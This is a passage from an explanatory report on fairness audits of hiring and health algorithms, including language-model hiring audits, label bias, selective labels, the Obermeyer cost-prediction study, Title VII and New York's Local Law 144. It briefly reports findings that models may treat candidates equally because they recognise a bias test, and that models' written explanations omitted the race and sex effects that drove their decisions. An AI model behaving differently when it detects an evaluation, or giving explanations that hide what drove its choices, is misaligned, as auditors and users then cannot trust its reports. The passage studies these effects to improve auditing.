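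A test that finds no disparity may be too weak to detect one. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in their data. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

### From a score gap to an impact ratio

A gap in average scores affects selections only when it moves people across the cut-off. Suppose the model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and average 60 under group A names and 59 under group B names. The impact ratio then depends on how selective the employer is.

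| Cut-off | Selected, group A names | Selected, group B names | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 82% | 0.97 |
| 60 | 50% | 46% | 0.92 |
| 70 | 15.9% | 13.6% | 0.86 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 |

A one-point gap is trivial for an employer that interviews most applicants, but it breaches the four-fifths rule for one that interviews only the top 2%.

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose both groups average 60, but the standard deviation is 10 for scores under group A names and 8 for those under group B names. At a cut-off of 50, group B is selected slightly more often. At a cut-off of 80, only 0.6% of group B is selected, which is 0.27 times group A's rate. An auditor should therefore report selection rates at the employer's actual cut-off as well as the gap between average scores.

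### What recent audits have found

The largest recent audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), closely follows the field experiments. It asked 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and say "yes" or "no" to calling back each applicant. Each model judged 24,024 Black–white pairs for about 6,000 real US vacancies. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, though two of these lost significance after a correction for multiple tests. The other four had no clear gap.

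The callback rates make it possible to work out approximate impact ratios.

| Model | Callback rate | Race gap | Pairs favouring white name | Pairs favouring Black name | Implied impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 2.1 points, white | 953 | 443 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | 3.0 points, Black | 1,460 | 2,183 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 53% | 0.7 points, Black | 193 | 354 | 0.99 |
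| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | 0.1 points, not significant | 871 | 904 | 1.00 |

All four models pass the four-fifths rule easily. The only implied ratio below 0.8 in the published results was about 0.79, for men. It came from Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, which favoured women by 5.8 points at a callback rate of 25%.

Changing the name altered GPT-5.4-mini's answer in 1,775 pairs, more than three times as many as for Gemma. GPT-5.4-mini still looks fairer by average gap, because its changes in the two directions almost cancelled out. Some of these changes may be random, since language models can give different answers even at their least random setting, but an applicant who lost a callback would still have good reason to complain.

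Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar pattern when they had four models write nearly one million résumé summaries. Changing the name left the facts in the summaries largely stable but slightly altered the evaluative language, mostly at the extremes. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from these summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps could miss.

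Age may be a bigger problem than race or sex. Bone and colleagues tested ten open models on 76 occupations, using graduation dates to signal age. All ten chose applicants over 45 less often than applicants under 35, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points, while most mildly favoured Black and female names. Older applicants would find it hard to avoid this penalty by applying elsewhere, because the models tended to agree. In 20.1% of the cases with an older applicant, at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival candidate, compared with 14.5% of the cases with a younger applicant.

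### Why audits disagree about who is favoured

Earlier audits have produced conflicting results, even for the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists two audits of GPT-3.5 that found bias against women or minorities and a third with mixed results. In the third, GPT-3.5 and a Llama model preferred female names when choosing between candidates but suggested lower salaries for women when judging candidates one at a time.

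Lukk suspected that the question's format was responsible and tested this with 600 requests for charitable aid and 14 models. When the models rated requests singly, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants on a five-point scale. When they ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than white claimants. In a third task, the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. If the requests differed only in the claimants' names, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, so that the test was less obvious, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

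Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the same reversal in hiring, lending or medical triage when they sent 40,726 requests to five models current in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and white names was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. They could also rule out a ranking penalty against Black names in hiring as large as the one Lukk had found for Asian names, but their lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

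Equal treatment in the obvious tests is hard to interpret. The models described 89% of these tests as checks for fairness or bias, so they might have ranked candidates equally because they detected the test. But they also gave tied ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby, which suggests that they may simply rank otherwise identical applications equally. Either way, an obvious side-by-side test reveals little about how a model will rank real applicants, whose CVs differ. Being listed first gained a candidate 0.11 places, an effect about as large as any group difference.

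The surrounding context can matter far more. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the racial gaps were close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points, and the largest gap in any setting was about 12 points. Removing the company's language about diversity made little difference. In the cases the researchers checked, the models' written explanations never mentioned race or sex, so an auditor who read only those explanations would have missed the bias.

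Gao and colleagues instead favour the explanation that developers have changed how they train models. Developers pre-train most models on large amounts of text, then post-train them to be more useful and better behaved. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the older bias and later moved models towards neutrality. However, they tested only one model from 2023, and an audit on Lukk's list found that another 2023 model, Claude 2.0, was biased in favour of women and minorities. Bone and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by comparing each model before and after post-training. On average, post-training shifted decisions towards Black applicants, but almost all of the shift came from two of the ten models.

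These explanations are compatible, and disagreement about the direction of the gaps is more likely because most of them are small. The test should therefore use the exact model, prompt and format that the employer will use, and be repeated when any of them changes. The employer may not know when that happens. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated a test of simulated investment decisions over 13 months, making 248,400 requests to models from five providers. Only one of the original four models was still available under the same name a year later, and its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The preference persisted in every model tested, so an old audit might get its direction right but its size wrong.

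### Checking fairness fixes and single decisions

Researchers can also use paired data to check whether a fairness fix helps individuals, because the data show how the same applicant would have fared in another group. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) examined a common fix, in which developers resample the training data until each group has the same hiring rate. The study used data from a field experiment in which older applicants had received fewer callbacks than otherwise identical younger ones.

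Classifiers trained on the adjusted data looked unbiased by conventional measures. But *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that a disparity of 10 percentage points remained once the researchers corrected the test data for the employers' own bias. The classifiers had seemed fair because the uncorrected test data was biased. Sariola (2025), summarising the research in *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*, adds that when the team altered the data so that one group really was better qualified, fixes designed to equalise outcomes began to create discrimination.

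Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal calculations. They found patterns in those calculations that differed between racial groups and between men and women, and shifted them to a neutral midpoint. In paired tests of the open models they could modify, the gaps were then below 2.5 points, even in the realistic settings.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes running a paired test on every real decision. The auditor scores an applicant $x$, changes the inputs that reveal group membership to the values of the advantaged group, and scores the altered applicant $x'$:

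$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x')$$

If changing only the applicant's group moves their score across the cut-off, the auditor flags the decision for human review. In one example, a woman scored 28 and was rejected. When the inputs for sex, race and age were changed, she scored 66 and would have advanced.

Barach tested the method on a model trained on the Adult census data with sex, race and age among its inputs. Of 14,653 decisions, 0.9% were rejections that changing the person's group would have reversed. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts in score found 55% of these people, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because Barach defines harm by the same calculation that ranks the cases. An auditor who has the scores before and after the change could list everyone whose result changes.

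Deciding which inputs to change is the harder problem. Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women only from 0.08 to 0.45, because men and women also differed in education and working hours, which Barach left unchanged as legitimate qualifications.

### What changing a name can show

A name may signal social class as well as race. If employers avoided applicants called Lakisha because they assumed these applicants grew up poor, the experiment would partly measure class prejudice. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by using birth records to find the average education of mothers who chose each name, and found little relationship between the mothers' education and callbacks. They also found that an address in a better neighbourhood helped applicants with Black names no more than those with white names, which would be surprising if employers were mainly worried about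 class.

This evidence concerns employers around 2004, and a language model may have learned different associations. Bone and colleagues argue that class is unlikely to explain their results because they used 500 names per group, but a larger list does not help if Black names as a whole suggest lower incomes. A better check would vary class separately, for example by including names that suggest different class backgrounds within each racial group.

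Artificial cases also differ from real applicants. Bone and colleagues used structured profiles instead of full CVs, and Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles in each field. Real CVs contain other clues to group membership, such as colleges, clubs and writing style. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, several models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions on the basis of dialect alone. Auditors can use real CVs and several kinds of signal, but no paired test can show how the tool will affect the groups who actually apply, so they also need selection records.

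The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019) that race is not a separate attribute that can be changed while everything else about a person stays the same. On this view, being Black in the United States partly means occupying a social position that affects where people live, how institutions treat them and how others interpret their achievements. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), she and the philosopher Lily Hu similarly argue that some of the features a causal model treats as effects of sex may be part of what it means to belong to that social category.

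If they are right, putting a woman's name on a man's CV does not change only the person's sex. A three-year career break may also mean something different under each name, so the two CVs may not be alike in the way the test assumes.

One reply is that the experiment needs to change only the signal the employer or model receives. Bertrand and Mullainathan say that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds, and Kline and colleagues describe their experiment as changing employers' perceptions of race. Researchers can change a name on a CV without settling what race is. If the callback rate changes too, the employer has treated the two applications differently because of the name.

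This reply defends the experimental result but answers only part of the objection. An auditor still has to explain why a particular name, college or dialect counts as a signal of race, and which differences between applicants a fair employer may consider. The choice of signal can determine the audit's result, since a model may treat Black and white names alike and still penalise applicants who write in African American English.

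## What the measures take for granted

Before calculating a fairness measure, an auditor has to accept the outcome that the tool predicts, a list of groups to compare, and a boundary between the tool and the people who use it. The data also come from a society with a history of discrimination. If any of these starting points is wrong, a tool can pass the tests described so far and still do harm. The best-documented case comes from health care, where a company chose a poor outcome to predict.

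### A health algorithm that predicted costs

US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools.

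The researchers used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outsiders, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later health. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

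Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe.

The algorithm missed this because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, but they may also have needed transport, time off work and a doctor they trusted, which Ratti and Graves would call conversion factors. The study did not measure how much each of these mattered.

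The algorithm would have passed several standard checks. Race was not an input, so a paired test that changed only a patient's recorded race would have shown no difference. The scores were also well calibrated for costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Selection rates would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those automatically identified, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have flagged a disparity against white patients, whose impact ratio was 0.63.

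To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer's team simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Under the four-fifths rule, this correction would appear to make the disparity much worse, with an impact ratio of about 0.16 for white patients.

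The simulation relied on patients' actual illnesses, which a real model has to predict. To better estimate what a developer could achieve, the researchers trained three models in the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
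|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model flagged. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so the right target depends partly on what the programme is for. The researchers thought the company's choice to predict costs was reasonable on its face, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the rest of the industry made the same choice. But the algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs.

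The company repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company predicted an index that combined health and cost instead, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. At the time of publication, the researchers were working unpaid with the company on a better model for a future release.

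### Label bias and construct validity

The health algorithm is an example of label bias, a systematic difference between the outcome a developer cares about and the one the data record. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes it as present in virtually every real-world use of such algorithms. A criminal risk tool, for example, predicts arrests because nobody has a complete record of crimes.

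Label bias can make an unequal tool look equal. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the hiring tool recommended 80% of the qualified people in each group. Suppose a panel of managers had decided who was qualified and had overlooked 60 of the 200 qualified people in group B, leaving 140. If the tool had learned from similar judgements and recommended those 60 as rarely as the others the panel considered unqualified, it would have recommended about nine of them. The true-positive rate for group B would then be about 61%, but the auditor would still report 80%.

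It also undermines the common advice to give a model as much information as possible. Suppose the police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. Ann lives in the first and Beth in the second, and each has two past arrests, which suggests that Ann committed four offences and Beth eight. If people tend to move halfway back towards an average of four, Ann will commit four more offences and Beth six. But the police will arrest Ann twice and Beth 1.5 times on average. A model that knows where they live will predict arrests better, but it will wrongly rank Ann as more likely to offend than Beth.

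Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a general condition for leaving an input out. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the recorded one, $Z$ the input in question and $X$ the other inputs. If the model's prediction is linear in $Z$, leaving $Z$ out improves predictions of $Y$ when

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)]\big) = -\operatorname{sign}\big(E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)]\big)$$

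Among people who are otherwise alike, $Z$ goes up with one outcome and down with the other. A developer can check how $Z$ relates to $Y'$ but usually has to assume how it relates to $Y$.

They also tried this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. Both of their models predicted costs, but one used 150 inputs and the other used 128, leaving out demographics and past costs. At every programme size, the smaller model found more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year.

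Social scientists have long had methods for catching measurement problems, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply them to AI in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as health need or teaching ability. Measurements of a construct should be reliable, meaning they stay stable when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next.

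Measurements should also have construct validity, meaning they capture what they are supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach divide this into seven aspects, which the table applies to a hiring tool whose developers treat supervisors' ratings as a measure of good work.

| Aspect | General question | Question about supervisors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Do obviously strong employees get high ratings? |
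| Content validity | Do they cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Do the ratings ignore help given to colleagues? |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with established measures? | Do they match sales figures or error counts? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they pick up some other construct? | Do they depend on whether the supervisor likes someone? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related outcomes that were not used to produce them? | Do highly rated employees do well in later jobs? |
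| Hypothesis validity | Do they support well-founded theories about the construct? | Do ratings rise after useful training? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use them? | Do employees start working to please the supervisor? |

Medical costs are a plausible measure of health need because sicker people generally cost more to treat. But they lack content validity because they also reflect access to care, and they lack predictive validity because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health.

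Jacobs and Wallach also count it as a failure of discriminant validity that only 18% of the patients identified for the programme were Black. That figure alone does not show a problem, because it is higher than the Black share of the sample. The evidence of bias comes from comparing the health of patients with the same score.

Agreement between tools can be misleading too. COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably match those of other tools that rely on arrests, and all of them could be wrong about crime in the same way.

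### When outcomes are missing for rejected people

Even a valid outcome may be known for only some people. An employer learns how well someone does a job only after hiring them, and a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only after lending to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

If the employer in the example hired everyone the tool recommended, the auditor would learn that 240 of the 300 people hired from group A and 112 of the 152 hired from group B were qualified. The auditor would not learn how many of the people the tool rejected were qualified. The tool rejected 248 people from group B, so the true-positive rate for that group could be anything from 31%, if all of them were qualified, to 100%, if none were.

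If an auditor uses only the people with known outcomes, who are the people hired, the true-positive rate is 100% in both groups, because every qualified person in that sample was hired. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap calculated this way is always zero, however many qualified people the tool rejects. Selection rates avoid this problem because they do not require outcomes.

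The auditor could instead use a second model to estimate which rejected people were qualified. For the gap in base rates between groups A and B, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

$$\text{estimated gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_A\,\epsilon_A - r_B\,\epsilon_B)$$

where $r$ is the share of a group that the tool rejected and $\epsilon$ is the average error of the estimates for those people. In the example, the true gap is 15 percentage points. If the estimates are correct for group A but 10 points too low for the 62% of group B that the tool rejected, the estimated gap is about 21 points.

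Valdrighi and colleagues also designed a learning algorithm that is rewarded for accepting a wider range of people, so that it gathers evidence about those it would otherwise reject. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as a system with access to every outcome. Employers may be reluctant to experiment this way with real jobs.

Bail decisions raise the same problem. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, defendants who cannot pay may stay in jail, so nobody can observe whether they would have come to court or committed another crime. But courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter ones would have detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how researchers have used this variation to compare algorithms with judges.

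Other researchers assume that if several decision-makers consistently reject a person, that person would have had a bad outcome. This assumption would be risky in hiring. Pymetrics' models rejected some applicants for every job they applied for, possibly because all their scores came from the same few games. An auditor who made this assumption would count those applicants as unqualified and the tool as right to reject them.

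### Who belongs to which group

Fairness measures take group membership as given, but someone has to decide how to draw the categories. Obermeyer and colleagues counted patients as Black if they identified as Black, including those who also identified with another race. Another team could reasonably have counted this last group separately. Jacobs and Wallach describe race and gender as contested constructs whose meanings vary between cultures and over time.

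A person's recorded race can depend on the conditions an auditor is studying. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, cite research showing that unemployment, imprisonment and poverty affect how people classify their own race and that of others. They also point out that unfair treatment may not be limited to legally protected groups. If an employer's performance ratings depend on height or weight when neither matters for the job, short or heavy employees have a legitimate complaint that an audit by race and sex will miss.

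Some injustices involve no difference between groups. A judge who denies parole to everyone without reading their cases violates each prisoner's right to proper consideration. Comparing groups would not reveal this, because the judge treats them all equally.

### What people do with the output

The hiring tool only makes recommendations, and the impact ratio can change when recruiters choose among the recommended applicants. An auditor who looks only at the tool's output will miss a gap that the recruiters create. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of mistake the framing trap. Designers define the system so narrowly that they leave out people and institutions whose decisions affect whether the result is fair.

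The effect of a prediction also depends on what people use it for. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a university that predicts first-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, using the predictions for admissions would count against them, while using the same predictions to offer extra support could help them.

People can, in principle, correct a tool's mistakes. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors received additional information about patients before deciding whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2% of enrolled patients, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. This difference could easily be chance (reported p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. The simulations left out some administrative and personal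 factors that affect enrolment, so the doctors may have had less freedom than this comparison suggests.

It is hard to test in advance how a tool and its users will perform together. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the available data come from the decision-making system the new tool is meant to improve. If judges have always detained a certain type of defendant, their records cannot show what would happen if a tool persuaded them to release those defendants.

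Decisions can also change who applies later and how qualified those applicants are. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fair decisions in every round do not guarantee long-term fairness, because the population reacts to them. An audit of one year's applicants would miss these changes.

### The ideal-theory criticism

Fazelpour and Lipton argue that many of these problems come from how fair-ML researchers approach injustice. When researchers choose a measure and then reduce the disparity, they assume an ideal of fairness, such as group membership making no difference to a decision, and treat any departure from it as unfair. This resembles what political philosophers call ideal theory, which starts with the principles of a perfectly just society and judges the real world by how far it falls short.

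One objection is that the distance from statistical parity does not show how a disparity arose. In US higher education, Black and white students are represented at different rates, and so are Asian and white students, so both differences violate statistical parity. But the Black-white difference comes from a long history of discrimination against Black people, while Asian students appear to be ahead of white students despite discrimination against Asian people. A university that knows only the rates has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

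Reducing a disparity without knowing its cause can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with data on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science, in which a model had to admit men and women at equal rates without using applicants' sex. It did so by favouring applicants in subfields popular with women, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This disadvantaged women who applied to work on machine learning, where the programme most lacked women.

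Fairness measures also don't show who should remedy an injustice. If schools discriminate against a group and its members then have weaker qualifications, an employer may find a large gap in its selection rates. The size of the gap does not show how much of the remedy is the employer's responsibility and how much is the schools'. Ideal theorists often assume that nearly everyone does what justice requires, so their theories offer little guidance to someone deciding what to do after others have failed to.

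Fazelpour and Lipton worry that companies will use the measures to deflect criticism. They cite pymetrics' 2019 claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias", a claim based only on statistical parity.

They still consider many of the measures useful diagnostics that can alert people to disparities worth investigating. They also keep ideals, but would treat them as hypotheses about how to solve a problem and revise any that fail in practice. Sahlgren's *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* defends the usual approach more strongly, arguing that ideal and non-ideal methods address different questions and can complement each other.

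The health study supports this more favourable view of measurement. Its main finding came from calibration, a standard fairness measure, which the researchers applied to illness as well as costs. Fazelpour and Danks note that other researchers have started to use bias in algorithms as a sign of unnoticed bias in the real world. Makers of fairness software have also taken up some of the criticism. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the user guide to the free toolkit Fairlearn, introduces construct validity and cites Jacobs and Wallach.

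Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only because they questioned the company's choice of target and had medical records to check it against. An auditor with the same formula and only the company's cost data would have found almost nothing wrong. A better target could bring more Black patients into the programme, but it would not remove the obstacles that had kept spending on their care low, most of which the company did not control.

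## What happens after the audit: the law and New York's experience

A disparity in an audit report can lead to a lawsuit, a redesigned tool or no action. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools, but its audit law doesn't require employers to do anything after they publish the results.

### From a flagged ratio to a legal claim

In the running example, the employer's tool recommended 50% of group A and 38% of group B. If a rejected applicant from group B sued under Title VII, they would first have to show this disparity, and the obvious evidence would be the impact ratio of 0.76 and the significance test.

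The employer then has to show that the tool serves a business necessity. It could point out that 78% of the people the tool recommends are qualified, compared with 44% of all applicants. The applicant could reply that the employer's records of who is qualified are biased.

If the employer succeeds, the applicant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed. Cen and colleagues explain that this means a practice the employer could have found without undue hardship, and that would have served the same goal with a smaller disparity. An applicant who can't prove this loses the case, however large the disparity. Title VII also refers to an employer that "refuses to adopt" the alternative, so showing that one exists may not be enough.

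The table compares the current tool with two possible replacements.

| | Current tool | Replacement 1 | Replacement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended in group A | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Recommended in group B | 152 | 164 | 164 |
| Qualified people among those recommended in group B | 112 | 112 | 124 |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Applicants judged correctly | 81.2% | 80.0% | 82.4% |

Replacement 2 might be a version of the tool that ignores career breaks and so finds 12 more qualified people in group B. It is more accurate than the current tool and has a smaller disparity, so it would be a strong candidate for a less discriminatory alternative. Replacement 1 has the same impact ratio as Replacement 2, but its 12 extra recommendations all go to unqualified people. The two sides would argue over whether Replacement 1 is still comparable to the current tool when it is 1.2 percentage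 points less accurate.

An employer that finds a disparity in its own audit can act before anyone sues, but the law limits what it can do. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, or using different cut-offs for different groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence to believe that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

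It is therefore safer to change the tool for everyone before using it on applicants, for example by dropping an input that does not predict good work. Lawyers still disagree about how far a developer may go in training a model specifically to reduce a racial gap.

### Showing that a better tool exists

A developer can search for a less discriminatory alternative by training many versions of a model with different inputs, or with a stronger or weaker penalty for disparity. The developer then compares the versions' accuracy and the gaps between groups, much as pymetrics does before releasing a model.

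A claimant usually cannot do this. Cen and colleagues imagine someone challenging a tool that screens written applications and video interviews. Training a comparable model takes more computing power than the claimant can afford. The employer cites trade secrets and refuses to share its training data or give access to the model, and the judge agrees. Methods exist for working out the full range of possible models, but they suit short lists of categories, not text or video. The claimant could look for a competitor's product that is equally effective and less discriminatory, but there may not be one.

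Cen and colleagues propose that the claimant prove that a better model exists without building it. They measure a model's performance by its loss, which is low when the model gives high scores to qualified people and low scores to unqualified people, and they measure disparity by the gap in average scores:

$$L(f) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log f + (1-y)\log(1-f)\,\big]$$

$$\Delta(f) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{group A}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{group B}]\,\big|$$

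Here $f$ is an applicant's score, between 0 and 1, and $y$ is 1 for a qualified applicant and 0 otherwise. If $f^*$ is the employer's model, the claimant wants to show that some model $f$ of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, satisfies

$$L(f) \le L(f^*) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(f) < \Delta(f^*) - \delta$$

This model would perform at least as well and reduce the gap by more than $\delta$. A large $\delta$ suggests that the employer could have found an improvement with a fraction of the effort it spent on its own model.

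The best available combinations of loss and gap form a curve called the Pareto frontier. If a model is on the frontier, any alternative with a smaller gap has a higher loss, so none counts as a less discriminatory alternative in this sense. A model far from the frontier has many less discriminatory alternatives.

The usual way to find the frontier is to train many models as large as the one in dispute, which is even more expensive than training a single alternative. Cen and colleagues instead derive an upper bound on the frontier that has, in simplified form, two parts:

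$$\text{lowest loss at gap } \Delta \;\lesssim\; B(N, D) + h(\Delta)$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of training examples. Only $B$ depends on them, and earlier research suggests that it shrinks roughly in line with $1/N^{\alpha} + 1/D^{\beta}$. The function $h$, which describes the trade-off between loss and disparity, is the same for small and large models. A claimant can therefore learn the shape of the curve from small models and calculate how far it would shift for a large one.

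To do this, the claimant trains a set of small models, varying how strongly the training penalises the gap, and plots each model's loss and gap. After repeating this with different model and data sizes, the claimant fits the constants in the formula and enters the size of the employer's model. As few as seven small models may be enough. The claimant needs test data, which both sides should already have from the first two steps of the case. The employer would have to provide a small sample of its training data and estimates of $N$ and $D$, which is less than claimants have asked for in past cases.

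The method depends on strong assumptions, including that belonging to a group shifts everyone's odds of a good outcome by the same factor, and that the best models miss the ideal prediction by the same average amount in both groups. In the experiments, the formula still worked when some of these assumptions failed, but the data were synthetic, so the formula's accuracy for a commercial hiring tool is unknown.

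Two further problems could matter in court. First, the formula uses average scores, which do not determine the selection rates at the employer's cut-off. Second, the models in the mathematical analysis can take group membership as an input. An employer that adopted such a model might face a disparate treatment claim, so a claimant would want to show that a model without that input could do nearly as well.

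Cen and colleagues say they cannot predict how courts will receive this kind of evidence. Even if it did not prove the claim, it might persuade a judge to order the employer to share more data or give access to the model. Developers could also use the method to check, with few resources, whether searching for a better model is worthwhile.

### What New York City requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, after two rounds of rule-making.

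The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Rules of the City of New York define that phrase narrowly. It applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives 40% of the weight to the tool's score, 40% to an interview and 20% to a CV could argue that the law does not apply. If it changed the weights to 45% for the score and 35% for the interview, the same tool would be covered.

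The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but it need not cover age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes this omission and the narrow definition of a covered tool partly to industry lobbying.

Auditors may not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. The city does not approve or list auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool, but DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the employer is responsible for ensuring that an audit takes place.

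Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

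The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

Neither the law nor the rules set a pass mark. DCWP's guidance says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". One example in the rules covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, far below the four-fifths threshold, but the example ends with the table of results. An employer with such a result could still face a claim under other discrimination laws, and DCWP refers complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

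Early news coverage gave a different impression. One outlet, quoted by Gerchick and colleagues, reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

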